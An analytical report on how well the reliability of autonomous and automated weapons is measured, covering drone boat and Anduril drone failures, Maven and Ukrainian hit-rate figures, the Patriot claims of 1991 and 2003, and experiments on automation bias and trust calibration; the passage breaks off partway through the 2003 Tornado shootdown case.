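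In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. Boats rejected their inputs and stopped, and crews spent the night towing them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal account excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen stopped. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is a reasonable response to bad input, but drifting boats are a hazard to others on the water.

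*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (Isegoria, 2026), which publishes an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an accident in June involving a BlackSea boat. A support vessel was towing the boat out to sea with its autonomy software, made by L3Harris, switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that disabled the safety lock, and the software came on. It required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, so the boat sped off while still tied to the towing vessel, which capsized and threw its captain into the water. When the boat turned back towards him, another captain steered his own vessel in between. The distance rule makes sense in open water but is dangerous when the boat is under tow, and a staged demonstration would probably never test it in that situation.

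In July, at a test meant to show off the Pentagon's leading drone boats, one boat stalled and another struck its side and jumped over its deck. Rival companies BlackSea and Saronic made the two boats. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, attributes the June and July accidents to both software failure and human error. The Pentagon then paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris said it stood behind its software and that the operator who sent the June command was not its employee.

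The accidents show how much the official record can leave out. Someone who relied on the April announcement would have had a much better opinion of the boats than the towing crews had by July, and the public learned of the failures mainly from leaks. The boats were unarmed, and the accidents are not evidence of how well software recognises targets. The tests were still useful. After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently, and rival companies began to share safety lessons. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August deadline instead of thousands. According to Manson, the people running it were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel, which seems sound given the evidence they had.

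### Anduril's crashes and its reply

In an Air Force demonstration over Florida in November 2025, a plane released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry munitions, which dived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports both failures, citing an Air Force test summary. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million.

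Anduril called the crashes isolated examples among hundreds of tests. In a longer reply, which Chomsky quotes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and said that it runs thousands of tests a year to find faults early. It also said that an Altius flew successfully two days after engineers paused a demonstration to fix a software fault in the launch process.

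Much of the reply is persuasive, because a developer who never has a failure is probably testing too gently, and journalists hear about crashes more often than about uneventful flights. But the reply does not give a failure rate. Two failures would be alarming in ten launches but might be acceptable in 300, and Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril said the drone had flown for more than 2,000 hours. Hours are a poor measure for a drone that may fail within seconds of its release, because the same total could come from 500 long flights or 4,000 short ones.

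The combat evidence is just as hard to combine. Early in the war, Anduril sent Ukraine about 40 small reconnaissance helicopters called Ghosts, which struggled against Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misjudged how terrain and jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril redesigned the aircraft and delivered the new version, Ghost X, in December 2023. RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they lost their links and missed their targets. Yet Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with its own Altius drones, and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, claims they have destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. These accounts could all be true, since the users, dates and versions differ.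 The value of the targets destroyed does not show how many drones were used, and Ukraine keeps weapon performance secret.

Ghost X also took part in a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, in January 2025, where a soldier's video showed one spinning out of control and crashing. Anduril blamed a rotor fault, which it says it fixed. It added that the brigade had flown nearly 400 sorties and "performed 300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without Ghost X. Calculating a failure rate from the 400 sorties would also require a count of failures. The 300% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what "effectively" measures. The brigade was also testing other new equipment as part of an Army modernisation effort, so some of any improvement may not have been due to the drone.

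### Maven in Army exercises

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has practised with Project Maven's target-recognition software since 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Bloomberg reported that the corps's soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and 30% for Maven in snow.

Commanders can draw only limited conclusions from these figures, which leave out the sample size, the soldiers' own score in snow, and how often soldiers and software mistook something else for a tank. Without the soldiers' score in snow, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the software and how much from the weather.

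The same exercises also produced results on speed. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that an officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that about 20 people using Maven could match the work that a targeting cell of about 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both comparisons measure workload. Organisers can count approvals as they happen, but to check whether each approved target was correct, they have to review the images against a reliable answer key.

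Later public figures have mostly been about scale. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, said that the system had more than 20,000 active users. Widespread use is some evidence that officers find the software helpful, since busy staffs tend to abandon tools that waste their time, but it does not show how accurate the software now is in snow.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

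Many Ukrainian attack drones use terminal guidance for the last stretch of an attack. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software steers towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that one such drone, the Bumblebee, from companies led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can complete a strike by itself once a person has selected the target, although drones of this kind are less accurate than skilled pilots. Because a person chooses the target, these are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Their hit rates measure how well software follows an object and can't be used to judge how well it selects targets.

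Published success rates vary widely. Anduril says that early in the war in Ukraine, jamming left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10–15%. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raises success from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimate that 60–80% of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones fail to reach their targets. Most of those that hit armoured vehicles fail to destroy them.

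None of these figures comes from a public log of attacks. Anduril's is the company's rough account of a whole class of drones, though it is more credible because it reflects poorly on Anduril's own early products. Bondar's appears to rest largely on what Ukrainian developers and soldiers say. Both know the weapons well, but the developers also have drones to sell. Watling and Reynolds give a wide range because results depend on the pilot and the part of the front.

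The reported success rate of guided drones can depend more on which drones are counted than on the guidance. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Jamming, gunfire and faults stop 45 before the pilot sees a target, and another 15 find nothing to attack. Pilots lock the remaining 40 onto targets; 30 hit, and 10 of those hits destroy the target. The hit rate is 75% of the drones locked onto targets but 30% of those launched, and 10% of those launched destroy a target.

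| What the unit counts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Hits per lock-on | 75% |
| Hits per launch | 30% |
| Targets destroyed per launch | 10% |

All three rates are valid. If unguided drones hit 15% of the time per launch, then guidance has doubled the hit rate to 30%, but someone who compares that 15% with the 75% per lock-on will think guidance has increased it fivefold. A commander deciding how many drones to send needs the figures per launch. The figure per lock-on is more useful for judging whether the software stays locked on a target when the link fails.

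Since 2024, Ukraine has given units points, exchangeable for equipment, for strikes they confirm on video. Video is much better evidence than a pilot's word, but units have no reason to submit their misses. The scheme can therefore produce a fairly reliable count of hits, but not a hit rate. Units with the most hits also receive more equipment, so a new guidance system may go to the best pilots and seem more effective because of their skill.

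### The Patriot claims of 1991

Patriot is an American air defence system. In its automatic mode, the computer selects incoming missiles and fires at them unless an operator intervenes, which makes it an autonomous weapon with human supervision. The US Army designed it mainly to shoot down aircraft and later modified it to stop short-range missiles. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq began firing modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Television viewers around the world watched Patriots launch and explode in the night sky.

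On 15 February President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon factory in Massachusetts that made the Patriot missile. He told the workers that Patriot was "41 for 42: 42 Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted". He used this combat report to argue that the war had disproved critics who doubted whether results from the test range would hold up in battle.

The Army lowered its claimed success rates after the war. In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) examined the evidence for the Army's latest claims.

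| When | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98%) |
| Soon after the war | US Army | 96% success |
| Later in 1991 | US Army | 80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | Over 70% in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel, with high confidence in destroyed warheads for about 25% of engagements |
| September 1992 | General Accounting Office | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |

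The 9% is the share of engagements with the best kind of evidence, such as a disabled Scud after a Patriot had exploded close to it, rather than an estimate of Patriot's success rate. In most of the other cases that the Army was confident about, radar data showed that a Patriot had come near a Scud but not whether it was near enough to destroy the warhead. The office concluded that the data needed to determine how well Patriot had performed did not exist. There were therefore no grounds for claiming 98%, though the true rate may have been higher than 9%.

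Part of the gap came from the meaning of "intercepted". An Army general later told Congress that Bush had been accurate, because an intercept meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. Hardly anyone who heard the speech would have understood the word that way. A commander deciding whether to keep troops in a town would want to know whether the warhead still exploded there.

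Crews and viewers also saw misleading evidence. A Patriot's warhead explodes when its fuse senses a target nearby, so a near miss produces the same flash as a hit. The fuse could trigger at several times the distance at which the warhead could destroy a Scud, and the crew's computer could still record a probable kill. The interviewer in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (Schneider) suggests that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater danger than killer drones, and the Patriot console is an early example of a misleading dashboard. The Iraqi missiles also tended to break up as they fell, scattering debris that looked like the result of a successful hit and gave Patriots false targets.

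The Army could have collected better data with its portable recorders for Patriot's computers, but American commanders did not use them because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. Their choice was defensible with missiles on the way, and it left the unrecorded engagements impossible to assess properly. Investigators surveyed damage on the ground, but sometimes long after an attack, when others had removed debris and filled in craters.

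Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and argued that Patriot might have destroyed almost no warheads. Raytheon and other critics replied that ordinary cameras were too slow to support that conclusion. The objection had some merit, because a Scud falling at two kilometres a second moves nearly 70 metres between frames. But the footage could still show a warhead exploding on the ground, so it was more useful for disproving claimed successes than for confirming them.

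On 25 February a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the system ran, and the battery there had been running for over 100 hours. The error made its radar search the wrong part of the sky for the missile, and the battery never fired. Israeli data had revealed the problem by 11 February, four days before Bush's speech. The Army warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

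Bush's method would have left out this failure because its denominator included only Scuds that Patriots had engaged. It also would not have measured how reliably the system distinguished friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, a weakness that led to Patriots shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

Bush was probably repeating what the Army had told him, and his confidence may have helped during the war. The United States wanted Israel to stay out of the fighting, and Israelis who believed in Patriot may have felt less pressure to retaliate. But after the war, politicians used the same number to argue for more missile defence, a decision that depended on how many warheads the system could really stop.

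### Letting use decide

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, the Pentagon effort to prepare a command for autonomous warfare, want evidence from use to count for much more. In a letter of 19 October 2026, they wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon is to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony* reports that the department also plans to try systems in combat where possible. In a speech covered by MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the value of any one type of drone.

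Judging weapons by how they perform in use fixes some weaknesses of approval on paper. A file may describe outdated software tested in a different climate, and it cannot show whether a tired crew can operate the weapon while the enemy jams it. Ghost's designers learned more about Russian jamming from a few months in Ukraine than from their own planning. Use also tests the connections between weapon, operator and unit, where the drone-boat accidents began. West and Strasiser want each regional commander to choose their own mix of systems, because the Pacific and Europe differ. That should help commanders judge weapons on evidence from the region where they would use them.

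Waiting also has drawbacks. Anduril quotes the view that an "85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether that is right depends on how the drones fail, because falling in an empty field is less harmful than attacking the wrong vehicle.

Competitions also tend to overstate the winner's success rate. Suppose 20 companies enter munitions that all have a true success rate of 70%, and each gets ten trials. There is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed in nine or more. The Pentagon might then buy that munition expecting it to work 90% of the time, although its true rate is still 70%. Organisers can correct for this by testing the winner again and using only the new score. Selection also affects combat success rates, because crews prefer to use a weapon where they expect it to work and may leave it in its box on a snowy day.

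If a system keeps its funding only when it performs well, a unit that favours it has another reason to count a doubtful case as a hit, as the Army did with Patriot's near misses. In The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, West and Strasiser promise that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and say they will work analytically with the services and the units that try out the systems. To keep that promise, they would need to define success before the first launch, log every launch, and have someone outside the unit and the company count the successes. Outside counting may be difficult, since a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review.

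Even careful counting will miss much of the harm to civilians unless someone looks for it. In *The Uncounted*, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017) compared the American-led coalition's records of air strikes in Iraq with their own findings from visits to strike sites and interviews with survivors. The coalition's data implied that about one strike in 157 had killed civilians, but Khan and Gopal found that one in five had. People had chosen those targets, and the coalition had video of many of the strikes, but overhead video often cannot show who is inside a building.

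When an autonomous weapon attacks, there may be nobody who looked at the target beforehand and can describe it later. The onboard camera usually stops at impact. Unless investigators visit the site or talk to witnesses, a strike on a family's car can go into the combat record as another destroyed vehicle and improve the score the Pentagon uses to decide whether to buy more of the weapon.

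## Experiments and surveys on how people judge a machine's reliability

Even a complete and accurate record of a weapon's performance helps only if the people who rely on it draw the right conclusions. Experimenters can test this in a laboratory, where they set a machine's reliability and so know when someone relies on it too much or too little. Nearly all the machines they study give advice, such as whether a distant figure is friendly, and leave the decision to a person. With an autonomous weapon, a person decides before the weapon has found a target, so the results apply only indirectly.

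### Telling people how often the machine is wrong

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. With help from a computer aid, the students judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid.

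This reaction can make people less accurate. Suppose a student gets 160 of 200 slides right and the aid gets 180 right. She would get 20 more right by always following the aid, even though she would see it make 20 mistakes.

Some students also learned why the aid might err. They trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the extra trust. An explanation can make errors seem less alarming without making them rarer. It is more useful if it tells people when to expect errors. A commander who learns that a recogniser confuses snow-covered lorries with tanks can keep the weapon out of snow, while learning only that neural networks struggle with unusual images would give the commander a reason to forgive errors without showing how to avoid them.

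Other experiments told people how reliable the machine was. Several were part of a Canadian defence project that *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises. They simulated a device that sends a laser query from a soldier's rifle to a possible target. If the target is a friendly soldier, a transponder on his helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so the user has to judge how strongly the lack of a reply suggests that the target is not a friend.

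*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) reports the main experiment. In a combat simulation, 24 participants had to shoot enemies but not friendly forces, sometimes unaided and sometimes with automated identification aids of differing reliability. Half the participants knew how reliable each aid was.

The experimenters measured reliance with signal detection theory, a statistical method that separates how well someone tells enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily she shoots (response bias). They calculated both from the share of enemies she shot and the share of friends she shot by mistake, then compared her response bias with the best one for that aid. For targets that do not reply, and leaving civilians aside, the best threshold for shooting is:

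threshold = (share who are friends ÷ share who are enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

The threshold is how many times more likely a soldier's other evidence, such as a uniform, must be if the target is an enemy than if it is a friend before she should shoot. If 80% of silent targets are enemies, and shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. She should then shoot even if the target's appearance is up to four times more likely for a friend than for an enemy. With a weaker aid, where only 60% of silent targets are enemies, the threshold rises to 0.67. A soldier who used 0.25 with both aids would be relying too much on the weaker one.

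The severity of each kind of error matters as much as the machine's reliability. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the threshold with the better aid rises from 0.25 to 2.5. An experimenter can set the severity of each error in the rules of a game, but in war commanders have to judge it. Two commanders who agree about a machine's reliability can therefore rely on it to different degrees without either being miscalibrated.

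Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their shooting to it more appropriately than those who did not. Those who did not know it had trouble estimating it. Trust was correlated with both participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability and how much they relied on it, but belief and reliance were not highly correlated with each other. Each group had only 12 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result supports giving users a figure for the aid's reliability instead of expecting them to estimate it from experience.

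How a reliability figure is displayed also affects how people rely on a machine. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared displays that showed the reliability of a target-identification aid during the task, either as a pie chart or as a mesh pattern. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the target's identity and the aid's reliability than when the two were shown separately. They also told friends from enemies better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a follow-up with still pictures this advantage appeared only when reliability was low. A unit could apply the same idea by printing a munition's success rate in snow beside the setting for snow, instead of in an annex.

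*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with sonar images of underwater mines. Participants searched the images without help, then with a recogniser that had a lower or higher false-alarm rate. The rate affected how readily participants reported a mine when they did not know what it was. Those who knew the rate responded more consistently and trusted the recogniser more. This may not be an improvement, because an alert from a recogniser with many false alarms is weaker evidence and should persuade people less often.

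A machine's overall success rate is little help in judging a particular case. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a simulator study of thirty instructor pilots who used a neural network that helps detect and deal with ice on an aircraft. Some pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while others also saw its confidence level as it changed. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to change a response that was not working.

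In a presentation on calibrating trust, Taylor cites that experiment and one by Okamura and Yamada (2020), who tested cues that warn people when their trust seems wrong. Every type of cue they tried improved calibration compared with no cue. Taylor recommends showing the cues only when trust clearly needs correcting, presumably because people stop noticing a warning that is always on.

Updates like these help only if the machine's confidence is accurate. An operator who followed the scores of the overconfident Air Force recogniser would have done worse than one who ignored them. Updates are also useful only if someone can still act on them. For a munition that has lost its communications link, the nearest equivalent is a forecast made just before launch, based on that hour's weather and the latest reports of what is in the area.

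### Following bad advice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can weaken people's control over an AI system. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the bias through two types of error in a simulated flight task: following wrong advice although reliable instruments contradict it (an error of commission), and missing something because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect aid made both types of error and monitored the flight less well than participants with no aid.

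A commander could make either error before launching an autonomous weapon. She might trust a planning tool that shows an area as empty even though a patrol has reported a market there, or she might not ask about civilians because the tool raised no alert.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports two experiments in which participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and made simulated decisions about whether to kill them. A robot commented on each identification, and participants could then change their minds. The robot's feedback was random, and it reduced the accuracy of their decisions by about 20% in both experiments.

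Worthless advice can do this much damage because people who are usually right lose more correct answers than they gain when they follow it. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time, and a robot that guesses between two answers disagrees with her half the time. If she gives way in two-thirds of these disagreements, her accuracy falls to about 57%, a drop of nearly a fifth.

Participants were more willing to change their answers when they had been wrong at first, which gave them some protection against bad advice. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian ally than one of an enemy. The experimenters infer that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. This is mildly reassuring for systems that require human approval of each target. Autonomous weapons attack without that approval, so this reluctance can affect their attacks only through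 the limits people set before launch.

### A little knowledge of AI

People who know more about AI do not always judge its advice better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they tried to identify ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, and some or all of the identifying features were hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and participants could switch to it. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was a human or an AI, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training"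 or was still being tested and trained, and whether its suggestion was correct.

They also scored each person's background in AI based on knowledge, experience with the technology, and familiarity with it through news, friends and other sources. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how often people switched after an AI's advice.

| Type of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
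|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to overconfidence. People who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it. A little exposure makes them feel they understand it before they have learned its limits. People who know a lot can tell when to check its output. For example, an official may have read that neural networks often beat people at recognising images, but not that their accuracy can collapse when the camera angle changes. She might approve a weapon that a complete novice would have questioned.

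The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker for people who know a lot. Knowledge made up only a fifth of the combined score, and just 25 of 9,016 respondents got full marks on both knowledge questions. The 16% in the last row also seems to be the model's estimate for a combined score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. So the model supports a rise in switching followed by a fall, but it hardly supports the claim that people with the most background switch less than people with none.

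Switching is also not the same as automation bias, because it is sensible when the advice is better than one's own judgement. The advice in this experiment was correct about half the time, so it contradicted participants' first answers in about half the rounds, regardless of their skill. If people seldom switched when the adviser agreed with them, a 25% switching rate means they switched in about half of all disagreements, and a 20% rate means about two in five.

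The direction in which people switched their answers is stronger evidence for the value of knowledge. Among participants who did badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than spoiling a right answer, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Those with more background were better at recognising when the AI was right, not simply more suspicious of it.

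Telling people that the AI had completed extensive testing and training, rather than that these were still under way, raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. It made more difference to people who already trusted AI and to those with perfect practice scores, who switched about 20% of the time when testing was described as complete and 16% when it was not. People who got every practice round wrong switched over a quarter of the time in both cases. The description gave no success rate or test conditions, so a good test report might persuade people more. But the result suggests that people least able to judge a task themselves may also pay the least attention to whether the machine has been tested.

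Participants were also poor at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right (53%), barely better than tossing a coin. People who do this badly have reason to accept almost anyone's advice. Participants with better practice scores switched less often, and an experienced air defence operator would probably have more confidence in her own identification.

In a later article on AI and nuclear stability, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people learn about AI systems and gain experience with them. That may be true in the long run, but if the curve holds for officers, a short introduction to AI could at first make those who have never used it more prone to automation bias. The survey did not follow anyone over time, so it cannot show whether the same person would move along the curve as they learned.

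### What officers say and what they do

Surveys reach people closer to real decisions about weapons, but they usually measure stated trust, not reliance. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) concludes from earlier research that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. In one of the Canadian experiments, for example, when experimenters changed how the rifle device switched on and how it displayed its answer, participants' trust in it changed, but their reliance on it generally did not.

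Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army War College and the Naval War College, where many future generals and admirals study. He asked about their trust in and support for uses of AI in war that differed in the level of command and the amount of human oversight. *AI and the future of warfare*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023, reports that officers could support a technology that they did not fully trust.

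An officer might doubt a weapon and still want it, without contradicting herself, because she expects an enemy to field one or because her present defences are worse. A survey showing low trust is therefore a poor guide to whether officers would refuse to use the weapon.

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a survey of trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Many were reluctant to deploy alongside robots that could use lethal force on their own. The trainees may command units that have such robots, so their reluctance could affect how armed forces introduce these weapons. But most had not yet commanded anyone in combat or worked with these systems, and their views may change when they do.

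Surveys of elected or appointed officials are rarer and may not include anyone who approves weapons. For *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed US local officials about their support for several uses of AI. Local officials make decisions about public technology, but they do not authorise attacks, and supporting a use of AI is different from judging how reliable it is.

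None of these answers can show whether someone's trust is calibrated, because a question such as "Would you trust an autonomous weapon?" has no correct answer unless it specifies the weapon and the conditions. A better survey would give officers a weapon's test record, describe a planned attack and ask how likely the weapon is to hit a wrong target. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with results from trials the officers had not seen. If officers forecast a 5% error rate for attacks in snow and the weapon erred in 20% of the snow trials, they would have trusted it too much, even if they had said they distrusted autonomous weapons in general.

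A few experiments have measured what military personnel do. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve US military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and threatening targets while wearing goggles that let through varying amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The amount of light and the aid's reliability both had statistically significant effects. Live fire made the task more realistic than a computer game, but the targets could not shoot back and the sample was small.

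Expecting a threat can also affect whom soldiers shoot. In another part of the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether to engage the people they met. Before some sets of encounters, they read a warning of a general threat, which made them more likely to report that someone was hostile. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, and the warning did not significantly improve their detection of real enemies. A commander who has just read an alarming intelligence report may similarly be too ready to accept a machine's identification of an enemy.

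Well-calibrated use of a machine does not guarantee better results. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants tried to detect undersea threats with a machine that points out possible targets. Their use of the machine was reasonably calibrated, but during the hours when they were alert, they detected and classified targets no better with it than without it. The machine helped by keeping their detection from getting worse when they were tired.

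Fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms, so an exhausted operator's stated confidence may mislead a commander more than a rested operator's would. Participants' trust in the machine fell with fatigue or continued use, while their distrust stayed about the same, which suggests that trust and distrust are not simply opposites.

### Training and explanations

Training seems to help most when people see the machine fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid make a few errors during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but the training did not completely eliminate insufficient checking.

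This seems to conflict with the Cameron University studies, where students who saw errors distrusted even a reliable aid. Both findings could be true if people respond to errors by relying on a machine less, which helps those who rely on it too much but harms those who already rely on it too little. Trainers therefore have to know how reliable the weapon is and how much their trainees rely on it before they decide how many failures to show. An instructor who shows only the three worst misses from 300 launches may produce operators who keep a reliable air defence system in manual mode when they need the speed of automatic mode.

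The evidence on explanations is just as mixed. An explanation can make an answer look well considered without helping anyone check it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI recommendations with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues found the same effect with a simpler machine.

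Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check, for instance by highlighting a route through a hard maze. They helped much less when checking still took a lot of work.

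The two results are fairly consistent. If a recogniser highlights the part of an image that made it report a tank, an analyst can look there and may see that it is a tractor. A list of the network's most influential numerical settings, however accurate, gives her nothing to check in the image. An autonomous weapon attacks before anyone can inspect either kind of explanation, so the best time to use these explanations is during testing. Reviewers could check the images recorded in trials and reject a recogniser that got the right answers from the background instead of the vehicle.

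Disclosing a machine's reliability seems safer than explaining its reasoning, because a reliability figure can lower trust as well as raise it. But the figure has to come from conditions like those of the attack. If an operator of the rifle device learned that 80% of targets that didn't respond to it were enemies, and then moved to a sector where allied troops had no transponders, the figure would make her more willing to shoot those troops.

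### From the laboratory to a real decision

Horowitz and Kahn defend using ordinary adults as participants by arguing that the public is often a good proxy for elites, that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that few leaders have decades of experience with AI that would make them think differently. Their argument is reasonable for a quick visual judgement. It is less convincing for a colonel choosing a search area or a minister deciding whether to field a weapon, because they draw on professional knowledge and advice that the participants did not have.

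Mistakes in an experiment also have few real consequences. Participants in the robot experiments seemed to take their simulated decisions about killing seriously, since they were more careful about harming civilians, but nobody died or had to explain an error to an inquiry. Fear of an inquiry might make a real commander check more carefully, or follow the machine because that is easier to defend. Laboratory results can't show which effect is stronger.

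Experiments also differ from combat in the feedback people get. A student who sees the right answer after every slide can correct her opinion of an aid within minutes. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, point out that people need to recalibrate their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources. A commander who launches a munition beyond the front line has little evidence for doing this, because she may learn what it hit days later or never.

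These experiments also tend to study one person and one machine, but a decision to use an autonomous weapon depends on many people. CSET's *Trusted Partners*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that organisations, political systems and cultures all affect how people trust technology. An officer may rely on a weapon because her service approved it, without any view of its reliability. Experimenters could study this by giving a team of testers a weapon with a known weakness, passing the team's report through a lawyer, an approving official and a staff officer, and checking whether the commander still learns of the weakness.

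Senior political leaders are almost absent from the evidence. They have little time for experiments, and their governments have little reason to publish the results. They may also decide about a weapon only once, based on a briefing, and move to another post before anyone knows how it performed. The students at Cameron University had more chances to learn what a machine could do (200 slides, if they saw as many as the student in the example above), and they still misjudged it.

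## Cases in which commanders relied on automated systems

Accident inquiries show how trained crews and their commanders relied on automated weapons when lives were at stake, and sometimes what testers already knew about those weapons. The best-documented cases come from American air defence, which for decades has had weapons that can select and engage targets.

### Two Patriot shootings in 2003

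During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is an autonomous weapon only in its automatic mode, because an operator must approve each engagement in semi-automatic mode.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

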